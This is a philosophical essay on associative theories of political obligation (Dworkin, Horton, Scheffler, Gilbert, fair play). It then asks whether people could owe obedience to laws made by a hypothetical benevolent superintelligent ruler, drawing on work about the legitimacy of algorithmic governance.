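*In Defence of Associative Political Obligations: Part One* (Horton, 2006) attributes to Simmons the objection that most citizens do not feel "a deep, abiding concern" for all their fellow citizens. Horton replies that they care more than Simmons allows. Many accept a special duty to support destitute people in their own country through taxes, and some are ashamed when strangers in it live badly. Politicians who appeal to "fellow Americans" are not always insincere.

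Dworkin can reply differently, since he requires only that the community's practices express concern. But family duties seem to bind us partly because family members actually care about one another, and without that feeling it is less clear why the duties should remain. Diane Jeske, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presses this point. Citizens of a modern state have no personal dealings with most of their compatriots and don't know their characters, and she thinks that calling this a relationship of the relevant kind stretches the notion "beyond recognition". Christopher Wellman goes further and doubts that even family members have associative obligations.

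Defenders of the theory answer that relationships can be valuable in different ways. Love may be essential to the value of being a parent, and intimacy to the value of friendship, without either being essential to the value of sharing a country. This seems right, but defenders still have to explain what is valuable about sharing a country, and why that value should create duties as love and intimacy seem to.

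MIT OpenCourseWare's notes add that a friendship depends on loyalty in a way that a state does not. Secretly betraying a friend damages the friendship even if she never finds out, whereas secretly watering my lawn when the law forbids it leaves my country much as it was. Westmoreland thinks the comparison with the family also misrepresents law. Family members can leave their duties vague because they know one another, and a couple that starts to enforce its pre-nuptial agreement is no longer a family in Dworkin's sense. A state needs explicit rules, formal procedures and judges who give reasons, because its members are strangers. He fears that if strangers could make the same open-ended claims on one another as siblings do, each group would organise to press its own claims before the others did.

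Manson (2014), in *Are associative political obligations possible?*, accepts Dworkin's account of how roles create obligations but doubts that it applies to enough citizens. A person can hardly help thinking of himself as somebody's son, and that self-conception includes certain duties, but he can much more easily stop thinking of himself as a citizen who owes obedience. Manson concludes that associative political obligation is possible but not general, a conclusion that would trouble most theorists more than it would trouble Raz.

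### Why obedience?

Even if fellow citizens owe one another something special, it may not include obedience. Friends owe each other help, honesty and some patience, but they don't have to obey each other. Leslie Green objects that a duty to obey the law cannot be derived from the kind of obedience that associative duties sometimes involve. Manson replies that ordinary roles do include obedience of the right kind. A plausible example is a junior nurse, who has to follow the ward sister's instructions during a shift, including some the nurse thinks are pointless. But nurses choose their jobs, and Dworkin's comparison depends on involuntary roles, which provide fewer examples. Young children have to obey their parents, but adults don't, even if they owe their parents a great deal.

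Dworkin's best answer is probably that a community's practice determines what its members owe, and that a state's practice requires its members to obey the law. Samuel Scheffler has similarly argued that members of a group have reason for "doing one's share, as defined by the norms and ideals of the group itself". Laws define each citizen's share, just as a rota defines each flatmate's share of the cleaning.

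In a community of principle, however, this answer is less secure than it looks. *Associative Political Obligation as Community Integrity* (Brewer-Davis, 2015) quotes Dworkin's remark that each citizen is responsible for identifying the community's principles "ultimately for himself". If a citizen concludes that a statute violates those principles, fidelity to them might call for civil disobedience, as MIT OpenCourseWare's notes suggest. Dworkin could reply that respect for one's fellow citizens normally requires accepting their collective decisions too. But he would then have to explain how much weight those decisions carry against a citizen's own view of the principles, which is the question a theory of political obligation was meant to answer.

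Faggion makes the related argument that the concept of an associative obligation cannot account for precise moral obligations. Someone who knows she owes her brother care still has to work out whether that means a visit, a loan or plain speaking, whereas a tax code requires her to pay a certain sum by a certain date. Faggion also argues that family duties, even if genuine, could not justify the state in enforcing an obligation as comprehensive as the duty to obey the law.

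### Unjust groups

If membership by itself created duties, the oppressed members of an unjust state would have a duty to obey their oppressors. Dworkin avoids this conclusion by requiring equal concern for all members and by holding that a thoroughly unjust association creates no genuine obligations. Richard Dagger, the fair-play theorist, objects that Dworkin is then no longer relying on membership, because he has had to add justice or the nature of a true community. Dagger suspects that the duty really comes from this addition.

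Defenders reply that Dagger confuses what creates a duty with what prevents one from arising. A promise made at gunpoint does not bind, but a free promise binds because someone made it, not because nobody was holding a gun. Likewise, injustice may stop membership from creating obligations even though membership is what creates them where there is no such injustice. Others argue that fairness and respect are part of what it means to be fellow citizens, so oppressed people and their oppressors do not share a citizenship. In the same way, someone who has only ever robbed a person is not that person's friend, even a bad one.

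Brewer-Davis makes the opposite objection to Dworkin, that his conditions exclude too much. A woman whose father values his sons above his daughters may owe him some care in his old age, even though her family lacks equal concern. People living under a tyrant may owe it to one another to obey his laws if he would otherwise punish them all. She also doubts that duties must be personal, since a community may ask some members to pay higher property taxes for schools their own families will never use. In her view, Dworkin has confused what makes an association good with what makes it an association at all. A harmful contract can be as binding as a fair one if the parties knowingly and voluntarily agreed to it.

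She finds a better test in Dworkin's own account of integrity. By that test, people form a real community when they share a commitment to a body of principles, not merely when they live near one another or have the same glasses prescription. Her cases of family duty are persuasive. The tyranny is a harder case for her, because the duty there seems to come from the danger of collective punishment, and a stranger passing through would have the same reason not to expose people to it.

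### Dworkin's restatement

Dworkin returned to the subject in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), where he made dignity central to his argument. A state is a coercive association whose citizens take part in imposing collective decisions on one another. Being under other people's power in this way threatens a person's dignity. Dworkin thinks the threat can be removed only if the vulnerability is mutual, so that everyone accepts an obligation to abide by what the community decides. A citizen who helped govern others but exempted herself from their decisions would claim a standing that she denies them.

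This version doesn't depend on states being like families, and it makes the connection with obedience much clearer. It also limits the duty to obey. The chapter *Political Association and Dignity* draws from Dworkin's account a duty to resist, sometimes even violently, injustice that violates people's dignity.

Stoian (2012), in *Dworkin's associative political obligations and the anarchist challenge*, argues that the new version still does not explain why people have a special duty to their own state. He draws on Arash Abizadeh and Laura Valentini, who criticised the ordinary concept of coercion in a debate about whether justice applies between countries. The general difficulty is that a border guard who turns a foreigner away coerces him in the name of the citizens, so if coercion creates the relationship, the foreigner would seem to be part of it. Dworkin could answer that the foreigner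 has no share in making the decisions, so the vulnerability isn't mutual. Stoian also points out that people can't refuse to take part in the coercion, but this counts against Dworkin only if duties have to be voluntary, which Dworkin denies.

Faggion thinks that no revision would help, because Dworkin's theory of law prevents him from justifying political obligation at all. Dworkin's central idea is that all true values support one another, and by 2011 he regarded law as a branch of morality. One way to see the problem is that if moral argument already determines what the law requires, a citizen already has moral reasons to do it, and a separate duty to obey seems to add little.

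### Horton on being born into a polity

Horton's membership theory, in *In Defence of Associative Political Obligations: Part Two* (2007), is less ambitious than Dworkin's. Horton wants to show that it is reasonable for people to think they have political obligations, without trying to prove that they do. He begins with the familiar facts that we speak of "our" government and feel pride or shame at what it does. We also regard the threat of a penalty for unpaid tax as different in kind from a threat by an overenthusiastic collector for Oxfam, even if we would rather Oxfam had the money.

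Horton argues that any genuine polity provides the order and security that people need. This explains why polities are valuable but not why a person has a duty to one in particular. To explain that duty, he relies on the fact that most people find themselves members of a polity without choosing to be, and come to understand themselves partly through that membership. He makes the same point about parents. If duties to parents were only debts of gratitude, a man would have to compare everything that various people had done for him before he knew whom to look after. In practice, the fact that someone is his father can be reason enough to look after him.

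Unlike Dworkin, Horton does not require equal concern, and he says his account isn't limited to liberal democracies, so it covers many more states. Critics such as Dagger object that he infers an obligation from people's sense of having one. Horton accepts that people can be wrong about their obligations, as when a woman feels grateful to the wrong benefactor, but he wants evidence before concluding that nearly everyone is deluded about political obligation. That is a fair demand, though subjects of hereditary monarchs once felt deep obligations to them, and many of us would now say those feelings came from upbringing and propaganda.

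### Scheffler on relationships worth valuing

Scheffler argues that when people have good reason to value a relationship, and don't merely identify with it, the relationship gives them reasons to act that they would not otherwise have. Someone who claimed to value a friendship but saw no special reason to help her friend would not really value it. Citizens can likewise have reason to value their membership of a society, and so have reason to do their share in it. He also holds that the value of membership depends partly on how just the society's institutions are, which gives him a reply to the worry about unjust groups.

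The difficulty is to show that citizens have reason to value their membership for its own sake. A person may value her state only because it is useful, as she values a reliable bus company. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise this as a possible difference between states and friendships. If the state is valuable only as a means, a citizen's reasons to support it look much like her reasons to support any useful institution, and she could have the same reasons to support useful institutions in another country.

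### Gilbert on joint commitment

Suppose two people are walking together and one of them strides off without a word. The other is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger who happened to be on the same path would not be. Margaret Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, in which people commit themselves to something as a body and so become what she calls a plural subject. Each then owes it to the others to do his part. She thinks that members of a political society are jointly committed to upholding its institutions.

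People can enter a joint commitment without deliberating and with little choice. They need only understand the commitment and be ready to take part, and their readiness must be common knowledge among them. Gilbert admits that the citizens of a given country may not meet these conditions. Her theory lies between consent and membership, and Horton, Dagger and Simmons all place it closer to membership.

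Simmons objects that Gilbert mistakes acquiescence for commitment, and reasonable expectations for rights. The housewives of Königsberg supposedly set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's daily walk, but their reliance on him did not oblige him to keep walking at the same hour. Simmons thinks fellow citizens are related in much the same way. Horton answers that, under English law, people may acquire a right of way across a farmer's land if he lets them walk there for long enough and they make plans on that basis. He thinks a moral duty could arise in the same way, and that people who regularly obey the law might bind one another by doing so. This example is a good reply to the claim that expectations never create rights among strangers. It is less clear that it supports Gilbert, because the walkers and the farmer have not committed themselves to anything together.

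Gilbert does not claim that the obligations of joint commitment are moral, and Horton can't see what other force they would have. If he is right, she may have explained why citizens feel entitled to rebuke one another for breaking the law without showing that they have a moral duty to obey it.

### Who counts as a member?

All of these theories assume that one can find out who the members are. Fossen (2025), in *Membership, Political Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, thinks this is a mistake. In his example, your friends urge you to join a protest to bring down the regime, and you don't know whether you should. An associative theorist seems to have a simple argument. Members of a polity ought to uphold its institutions, you are a member, and so you ought to uphold them. But you may be trying to decide precisely whether you still stand in that relationship to the regime and its supporters,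 and joining the protest would help to change the relationship. Fossen illustrates how to think about such questions with Tommie Shelby's work on what membership means for people who live with deep racial inequality in the United States.

Massimo Renzo tries to solve part of this problem by holding that people are members only if they endorse their role and could have left it had they wanted to. This frees anyone who has no reasonable way out. It also brings back much of the difficulty with consent, since many ordinary citizens can't easily give up their citizenship either. Fossen adds that Renzo's view still treats membership as a fact that settles the matter before the person has made up her mind.

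### Does fair play explain the duty better?

Westmoreland thinks Dworkin should have kept to fair play. He answers Dworkin's sound truck example much as Klosko answers Nozick's loudspeakers, by arguing that people can live decently without philosophy lectures but not without the basic goods that law provides. He adds that political authority can supply these goods only if people generally comply, so it is reasonable to demand compliance even from those who never asked for them.

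Westmoreland answers Dworkin's other objection by pointing out that a state does not have to be either the best available or merely better than nothing. He finds a test between these extremes in Dworkin's earlier book, *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), which imagines a judge who reasons that the constitution is sufficiently just for people to treat it as settled. Citizens who take the benefits of living under it must then take the burdens as well, until an amendment or a revolution replaces it. This test is vague, but the standard of equal concern is vague too.

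Westmoreland's argument won't persuade anyone who agrees with Simmons that people must accept benefits before they owe anything for them. It does show that fair play can explain two of the features that attracted Dworkin to membership, because on this account the duty is involuntary and people owe it to their own community in particular.

The two theories differ on whether members of a group have a duty to obey a state that protects everyone's basic rights but treats that group as less worthy than the rest. Suppose a religious minority has clean water, safe streets and honest courts, but the law bars its members from public office because the majority thinks them inferior. On Dworkin's view, they have no associative duty to obey, because the state does not show them equal concern. On Westmoreland's, they probably have a duty of fair play, provided that the state meets his minimum standard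 of justice. He regards this as an advantage of his theory, because justice is hard to achieve and few societies would pass a stricter test. Members of the minority could reply that they already pay for the water and the courts with their taxes, and are now being asked to defer to a law that insults them as well.

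## Can members owe obedience to laws made by an outsider?

A benevolent superintelligence would have no faith or family of its own to favour, so it would have no reason to bar a religious minority from public office. It might show people more equal concern than any human government has. Its subjects could still object that it is not a member of their community. Suppose they are right, whether or not it could later become one.

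Under Dworkin's theory, we then have to ask whether the subjects still form a true community and whether their duties to one another include obeying the ruler's law. A people can have duties to one another without a duty to obey whoever rules them. For most of the nineteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each ruled part of Poland. Many Poles felt they owed it to one another to keep their language alive, but few would have said they owed it to one another to obey the tsar. The three empires were far from benevolent, so the example does not settle what people would owe under a good outsider.

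### Does a true community survive?

Dworkin requires members to regard their duties to one another as special. They could easily continue to do so if a superintelligence took over an existing country and left its borders, schools and holidays alone. But if it redrew the map every few years so that each district matched a river basin, people in the same district would have little reason to feel a special tie. If one ruler governed the whole planet, its subjects would be all of humanity, and their duties as fellow subjects would not be special. Older countries might survive as communities, but each would be much smaller than the territory the law covered.

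The requirement that duties be personal causes less trouble, since it concerns what residents owe one another directly. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise the question of why Dworkin insists on it, when athletes seem to owe their duties to the team. The requirement is useful under an outside ruler because, if people owed their duties to the group as a whole, someone would have to act for the group, and the ruler might claim that role. When people owe their duties to each other, the household next door can complain about a green lawn, but the ruler can't complain on its own behalf.

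The members' practices must also express concern for one another's well-being. In the coordinator case, where the superintelligence only plans the work, taxpayers who pay to rebuild a province after an earthquake can still show such concern. In the provider case, the ruler's machines do the rebuilding and nobody outside the province gives up anything. The best interpretation is then that the *ruler* cares about the province. The other subjects may care too, and may show it by writing letters or taking in children, but it is not clear that such neighbourly acts amount to a political community.

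Equal concern raises a similar problem. A superintelligence could protect every subject equally without making them a community of equals, just as a landlord can treat all his tenants with the same courtesy while they despise one another. Dworkin's condition applies to the group's own practices, and it isn't obvious that laws made by an outsider are among them.

So a true community could survive under a nonhuman ruler, more easily in the coordinator case than in the provider case.

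### Generals and guest conductors

Dworkin allows hierarchy in a true community, as on a ship where the captain has the last word, so on his view an outside ruler's far greater power would not by itself prevent one. In *Law's Empire*, he argues that an army could qualify, but not a caste system, which treats some members as inherently less worthy.

Associative duties can exist within a hierarchy, which helps the case for obedience. A private soldier may have an associative duty to follow a general's orders, even though the general never takes orders from the private. If hierarchy is acceptable when it serves everyone equally, a superintelligence that gave all the orders for everyone's good might seem acceptable too.

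But generals are soldiers too. The equal concern expressed in the army's practices covers them, and their authority comes from a role within the army. A guest conductor is a better comparison for an outside ruler. She doesn't belong to the orchestra, yet a violinist who ignores her beat lets the other players down. He owes it to them to follow her because the orchestra, or someone acting for it, invited her. If a stranger walked in and began to conduct, even brilliantly, a player could ignore her without wronging anyone.

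Whether the community gave the ruler its role therefore matters more than whether the ruler is an outsider. If a community once gave a superintelligence this role by collective decision, the founding generation might owe one another obedience to it, much as the violinist does, though their great-grandchildren would have taken no part in the decision. If the ruler simply took over, its subjects would be like players with a stranger on the podium.

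### Whose law is it?

Dworkin derives from membership a duty to be faithful to the *community's* law, which he thinks integrity lets citizens regard as in some sense their own work. In *Law's Empire* he argues that a citizen can't treat himself as the author of laws that contradict one another in principle, and he connects this with Rousseau's idea of a general will. This weakens the case for a duty to obey an outside ruler. The ruler's laws might be perfectly consistent, but that would remove only one obstacle to citizens seeing those laws as their own work.

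Jean-Jacques Rousseau considered something close to this problem in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that understood human passions without feeling any of them, and that cared about our happiness though its own did not depend on us. He added that Greek cities had often asked foreigners to draft their laws. But he denied that whoever drafts the laws has any right to enact them. Only the people had that right, and they could not give it away even if they wanted to.

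Japan's constitution shows that a people can come to regard a law drafted by foreigners as its own. American occupation officials wrote most of it in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament debated and amended the draft before passing it, and the constitution then went unamended for more than seventy-five years. Some Japanese conservatives still call it an imposition, but many other citizens think of it as theirs. They have good reasons to, since Japanese courts interpret it, Japanese voters elect the government that operates under it, and the Japanese could have changed it. Subjects of an outside ruler that kept the power to make law would lack most of these reasons.

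A defender of Dworkin might look instead to Hercules, the imaginary judge whom Dworkin uses to explain his theory. Hercules has superhuman intelligence and patience, and he works out the principles that best justify all of a community's statutes and precedents. A superintelligence could presumably do this better than any human court. If it made law only by extending the principles it found in the community's own past, its subjects would have some reason to regard its laws as theirs. Brewer-Davis thinks that the rules of a community of principle try to spell out commitments its members already share, and that this gives the members a reason to comply. That could be so whoever wrote the rules.

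Hercules, however, interprets decisions that other people have made. Dworkin compares judges to novelists who each add a chapter to the same book. A superintelligence that took over a mature legal system would at first be adding to a book that others had written. Fifty years later it would have written most of the book, and when it looked for the community's principles, it would mainly be interpreting its own decisions.

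### Reasons that nobody can follow

Dworkin also asks citizens to do some of this interpretation themselves, much as Protestants wanted believers to read scripture for themselves. In a passage that the legal scholar Stuart Lakin quotes, Dworkin calls political obligation "a more protestant idea" than obeying decisions one by one. The Holberg Prize, which Dworkin won in 2007, credits him with seeing law as a way to move disputes into "the forum of principle". If a superintelligence made laws for reasons too complicated for any human to understand, its subjects could not take part in that forum.

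In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues against governments and companies exercising power through AI systems whose workings are secret or too complex to understand. He argues that they must meet a publicity requirement, meaning that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine whether those in power have a right to that power and are exercising it within proper limits.

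In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to choose a thousand litter constables at random. The computer notifies them in secret and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. If he had real authority, his order would give you a reason to do it. But neither of you can show that he has it, and Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give him authority.

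A nonhuman ruler could pass this test. Everybody would know that it ruled, and even a constable doesn't have to explain why he acted on one piece of litter and not another. Lazar's argument about equality is a more serious objection. He thinks social relations depend partly on how people understand them, so a person who cannot tell whether those in power treat her as an equal does not have an equal relationship with them. This is too strong as a claim about treatment, because parents who leave equal legacies to their daughters treat them equally even if neither daughter ever sees the will. It is more plausible as a claim about a political community, whose members have to be able to rely on their equal standing when they deal with one another.

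Lazar also gives the example of a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. He denies that this person is as self-determining as someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison isn't exact, because a ruler's success would not be luck. Still, a community that always did well by following instructions it could not understand would be hard to describe as living by its own principles.

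Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls asks that citizens be able to follow the justifications their rulers give. Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere with you, relies on citizens to recognise and contest arbitrary interference. Raz requires that subjects be able to judge whether an authority helps them do what they already have reason to do, though they need not understand its reasoning. A superintelligence could make all three requirements hard to meet.

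Rost's assumption concerns the kind of mind people have, so the unequal education that has often separated rulers from the ruled doesn't refute it. Medieval courts, for example, conducted business in Latin, which most people could not read. But a peasant's clever child could learn Latin and become a bishop's clerk, while no child could learn to think like a superintelligence.

He tests the assumption on a superintelligence with a limited mandate, using six standards that include accountability, the possibility of correction and freedom from domination. He finds structural failures on four of them. Better institutions might repair two of these failures by limiting the ruler's scope and making the system more resilient. He thinks the other two, incomprehensible reasons and permanent inequality of power, call for new political theory. A ruler that made all the law would presumably do no better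 than this limited one.

Rost also distinguishes understanding the reasons for a law from having a part in making it. He associates the first with Rawls and the second with Jürgen Habermas, who traces legitimate law to discussion among free and equal citizens. A superintelligence might learn to explain its laws very well, but its subjects would still have had no part in making them.

### Principles without the computation

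A defender of the ruler can answer that subjects need to understand the principles of their laws, but not the computation that applies them. Hardly anyone can follow an actuary's calculation of a state pension, but people can understand and argue about the principle that those who worked longer should receive more.

Lazar's own account supports this reply. He thinks those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, so they don't have to explain every decision to everyone, and explaining the system that produces the decisions can be enough. His example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayment from thousands of benefit recipients. It averaged each person's income over time, so someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have been earning all year. A person could understand this rule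 and see what was wrong with it without ever seeing the software.

Suppose the superintelligence announces that it divides the water by meeting medical needs first, sharing the rest equally, and distributing any surplus by lot. Residents could check much of this. As Lazar suggests for existing systems, they could ask what would happen to two households that were alike except for their religion, or whether a trivial change in the data would greatly change a family's allocation. They might also appoint a few trusted hydrologists to examine the details for them.

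The reply works less well where principles have to be weighed against one another. "Medical need comes first" doesn't settle how much water to give a child with eczema when an old man needs water for the vegetable garden that keeps him sane. The ruler may have weighed ten thousand such cases in a way no human could state as a rule. The principle it announced would then be a simplification, and that is all the residents would be checking. Human judges also find it hard to explain how they weigh competing principles, but another judge can hear the same case and say that the first went badly wrong. No human could review the superintelligence's decisions in this way.

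Dworkin's checkerboard statute shows why it matters for integrity whether residents can understand the ruler's reasons. Suppose the ruler permits watering on some streets and forbids it on others, with no visible pattern. It may have a principle that justifies the whole map, or it may have made an arbitrary compromise. If residents can't tell which, they can't rely on the law's coherence as a reason to regard it as their own.

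Even a perfect explanation of a law would not make the members its authors. A Norwegian who understands every principle of Danish tax law has no duty to obey it while she stays in Norway. So explaining the laws goes further towards meeting Lazar's publicity requirement than towards meeting Dworkin's demand that the law belong to the community.

The residents would come closer to being authors if their arguments could change the law. Suppose the neighbour who waters with a hose argues that the sprinkler ban should not cover her, because she uses a tenth as much water. If the superintelligence considers what she and her neighbours have said about fairness and amends the rule, she has done much of what Dworkin expects of a citizen. The ruler still decides which arguments are good. A supreme court does too, but unlike the residents, citizens who think their court is hopeless can amend the constitution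 or, eventually, replace the judges. Lazar would not be satisfied with a ruler that only listened. He thinks that the right to exercise power normally comes from the people's authorisation, and he says that even a wise and benign dictator gives his subjects good reason to overthrow him.

### The benevolent governor

People have long lived under laws made by outsiders, much of that time under colonial rule. Real colonial governments were often brutal and usually served the colonising country, so a fair comparison with a nonhuman ruler needs an imagined case. Suppose a foreign governor arrives on an island, lays water mains, sets up honest courts, sends no profits home and applies the same law to every islander. Many people would say he still has no right to rule and the islanders don't owe him obedience.

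The islanders remain a community, and they may well owe it to one another to leave the water mains alone. But Dworkin's theory is hard to apply to the governor's laws as a whole. If the relevant community is the empire, its practices don't show equal concern, since only people in the home country choose the government. If the relevant community is the island, the law is not its own. A superintelligence that belonged to no other people would have no home country to favour, but its laws would still come from outside the community.

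John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, defended foreign despotism over peoples he considered unready for self-government, provided that it aimed at their improvement. Few philosophers would now defend that view. Mill also thought such rule usually went badly, because the rulers did not understand the country and answered to a public at home that knew little about it. A superintelligence might understand its subjects better than they understood themselves, and it would answer to no public elsewhere. If these were the only objections to foreign rule, there would be no objection to rule by a benevolent superintelligence.

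In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), the political philosopher Lea Ypi argues that the distinctive wrong of colonialism is that it creates and upholds a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. Colonisers also committed murder and theft, but those are wrong anywhere. Her argument does not rely on the claim that the colonised had rights over their territory. Outsiders may propose to trade with people or even to unite with them, but they may not impose the terms. On this account, a governor's good intentions and public works, such as water mains, do not remove the wrong.

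Some of this applies to a nonhuman ruler. Its subjects, like the islanders, would live under terms they had no part in setting. But colonial rule also sets some human beings above others. An islander knows that a clerk in the capital has a vote on her future and she does not, because the empire counts him as a full citizen and her as something less. Under a superintelligence that ruled everyone, no human being would have a say, so none of its subjects could take their own lack of one as a sign that other people thought them inferior.

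Whether the remaining inequality is a wrong depends on how one reads "equal and reciprocal terms". If the phrase applies only among people, the subjects could have such terms with one another, except that none of them chose the terms. If it also applies between people and their ruler, the arrangement fails by definition. The first reading suits a ruler that is more like a sophisticated institution than a person. Yet people who have no say in how they must live and no right to answer can feel humiliated, even if sharing that position with everybody they know may make it less insulting.

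All of this changes if one country built the superintelligence and installed it over the others. Even if the ruler treated everybody impartially, the people of the other countries could make the islanders' complaint in full against the country that installed it.

### After four generations

Other theories of membership don't require subjects to make their own laws. Horton's may be the most favourable to an outside ruler. He confines his argument to independent modern states, so applying it here goes beyond what he claims. But a competent superintelligence would easily provide the order and security he asks for, and people would be born into its polity as they are into any other. The remaining question is whether they would identify with it.

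The great-granddaughter of the first subjects might grow up with stories about the winter when the ruler kept the city warm. Horton, following the political scientist Rogers Smith, thinks such stories help form a person's political identity, as stories about the Founding Fathers do for Americans. He also thinks acknowledging a common political authority is more important than endorsing its practices, so she could complain about the ruler constantly and still think of it as hers.

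The alternative may no longer make sense to her. Horton discusses Jim Jarmusch's film *Ghost Dog*, whose hero tries to live as a samurai in modern America and can't, because the society that had samurai no longer exists. After a century of rule by a superintelligence, "free citizen of a self-governing republic" might likewise be an identity that people could only imitate.

On Horton's account, citizens commonly see their government as acting in their name, but it is doubtful that a member would see a superintelligent ruler this way. Suppose the ruler breaks a promise it made to the people of another territory. If she feels ashamed, her relationship to it resembles a citizen's relationship to her government. If she sees the broken promise only as a misfortune for those people, she may live under the ruler's authority without identifying with the polity it rules.

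A stronger objection is that a ruler can cause people to identify with their polity. Horton wants evidence before he will believe that nearly everyone is deluded about political obligation, and a superintelligence that ran the schools and wrote the stories would supply plenty of it. Colonial governments also taught children to love a distant crown, and some did. Horton's theory seems to imply that those who identified with the empire had political obligations to it, as long as it kept order. People who find this unacceptable will probably reject the same conclusion about the great-granddaughter.

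Scheffler's theory asks whether a subject has good reason to value a relationship, not only whether she does value it. She plausibly has good reason to value her ties to the other subjects because they share a history. Her tie to the ruler looks more like a passenger's tie to a reliable bus company. She would be sorry to lose it, but switching to another wouldn't be disloyal. If her duty is to do her share as the group's own norms define it, a share defined by the ruler counts only to the extent that the members have adopted it.

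### Accepting a ruler together

Gilbert's theory of joint commitment comes closest to explaining how members could owe obedience to an outsider's laws. On her view, people can be jointly committed to accepting a particular ruler, and each then owes it to the others to go along with its decisions. The ruler doesn't have to be a party to the commitment.

Two friends on a long drive might agree to follow the satnav wherever it sends them. If the driver leaves the route without a word, his passenger can rebuke him, as the walker could rebuke his companion. The satnav has no grounds for complaint, and it did not have to join the trip for its directions to matter.

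On Gilbert's account, a whole population could commit itself to a superintelligence in the same way. The members would then be obligated to follow silly directions as well as sensible ones, so Gilbert can explain content-independence much more easily than Hart or Klosko can. The obligation would also survive any one member's change of mind, because she thinks one party normally can't cancel a joint commitment alone. The friends can agree to switch the satnav off, but the driver can't decide that by himself.

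It is hard to tell whether a population has made such a commitment. Obedience to a ruler that people can't resist is poor evidence that they are ready to uphold its rule together. How they talk to one another would be better evidence, for example if a neighbour who saw the green lawn said "we don't do that here" rather than "you'll get a fine". Gilbert thinks that even coerced agreements can create the kind of obligation she describes, so a population that agreed out of fear might still have committed itself. This makes the theory easier to apply but less attractive, since the people of a conquered city could then owe it to one another to put up with their conqueror.

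Since Gilbert doesn't claim that these obligations are moral, she could accept this and add that other considerations may easily outweigh them. But the joint commitment would create a moral duty to obey only if there were a further reason why it is wrong to let down the people one has made it with. In the car, the reason might be that the passenger relied on the driver, or that he gave her his word. Among millions of strangers under a ruler that would keep order anyway, it isn't clear what anyone relied on. And a young woman who has paid her fines, kept her thoughts to herself and never spoken of the ruler as "ours" may not have joined the commitment.

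## Could a superintelligence be a fellow member or a co-participant?

Unlike a satnav, a superintelligence might have grounds for complaint when people ignore its instructions. If it drew on the same reservoir as the residents and kept to the same water restrictions, a resident who broke them by watering her lawn might wrong the ruler as well as her neighbours. If it belonged to the community, its subjects could no longer object that an outsider made their laws.

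### What a participant does

Under the principle of fair play, a participant restrains itself, bears a burden in doing so, and benefits from other participants' restraint. Suppose the superintelligence runs on computers that need cooling water from the town's reservoir. In August it puts off some of its own work to use less water.

When the ruler keeps to its water quota, this looks like restraint, since it could take more. If its designers had made it unable to exceed the quota, it would be more like the residents whose sprinklers it shut off with a valve. A built-in *unwillingness* seems less of a problem. Some people could never bring themselves to steal, and we still say they respect other people's property.

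The ruler also sets its own quota. Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot be subject to the law, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who is bound only to himself is not bound. But the residents can drink the water the ruler leaves in the reservoir, whether or not anyone could have forced it to hold back. If the ruler kept to its quota through several dry summers, the residents would have some evidence that it regarded the rule as binding.

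It is harder to say whether restraint would burden the ruler. It would if the ruler had projects of its own, such as a proof it wanted to finish by September. But a ruler that wanted only its subjects' good would give up nothing it wanted, which counts against treating it as a participant just as it counted against owing it gratitude. A devoted mother may want nothing more than her baby's health, yet sitting up with him all night still burdens her, because she needs sleep whether or not she cares about it at the time. Restraint could burden a superintelligence in this way only if things could go better or worse for it, and nobody knows whether they could.

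In the coordinator case, the superintelligence would benefit from people's restraint, because the households leave it cooling water and human engineers maintain the pumps. In the provider case, it has its own power stations and desalinated water. It might gain a little from people not vandalising its machines, but it could probably protect the machines itself.

Suppose the ruler meets all these conditions, and its restraint saves as much water as ten households do by leaving their sprinklers off. Each household then gets 0.3 units from the ruler. A hold-out gets those 0.3 units plus the 2.97 that its ninety-nine neighbours provide, so about nine per cent of its obligation is to the ruler. This gives the ruler a complaint about the hold-out's green lawn, but not about a resident who smokes in her kitchen. A market garden that saved as much water would have an equally strong complaint, but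 nobody would think it had a right to govern the town.

### Can the ruler owe anything?

If the ruler is a participant, it has duties too. The residents should then be able to complain that it treated them unfairly, and not merely that it malfunctioned, if it drained the reservoir to finish its proof. Philosophers debating legitimacy have touched on whether software can have duties.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, worries about governments that rely on algorithms people can't understand. He describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is shelf space. Very different products sit side by side, and workers can find them only by following a route that the algorithm plots. Everyone knows why the company uses the system, but no human could keep track of the shelves. Danaher thinks public decisions could gradually go the same way, and he argues:

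1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

In his view, respect for citizens' moral equality requires that they be able to scrutinise the factors a system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so. He still doubts that people should simply resist such systems, which may produce better outcomes and, if carefully designed, less biased ones. He sets aside artificial agents that seize power and use it for their own ends.

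Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. But algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be under these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human governments apply to them with somewhat less force. Volkov thinks critics of rule by algorithms need a new argument, but he does not conclude that such rule is legitimate.

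His point is plausible for simple systems. A planning officer who refuses to explain why she rejected an application breaches a duty to the applicant, but if the town allocates building permits by lottery, the lottery has no reasons to give the losers and no duty to explain the result.

If the ruler can't have duties, that counts against treating it as a participant. Fair play and membership both involve reciprocity, and such a ruler couldn't owe its subjects restraint or concern. The subjects might still owe it something, as adults owe care to a baby without expecting anything back, but adults have no duty to obey the baby.

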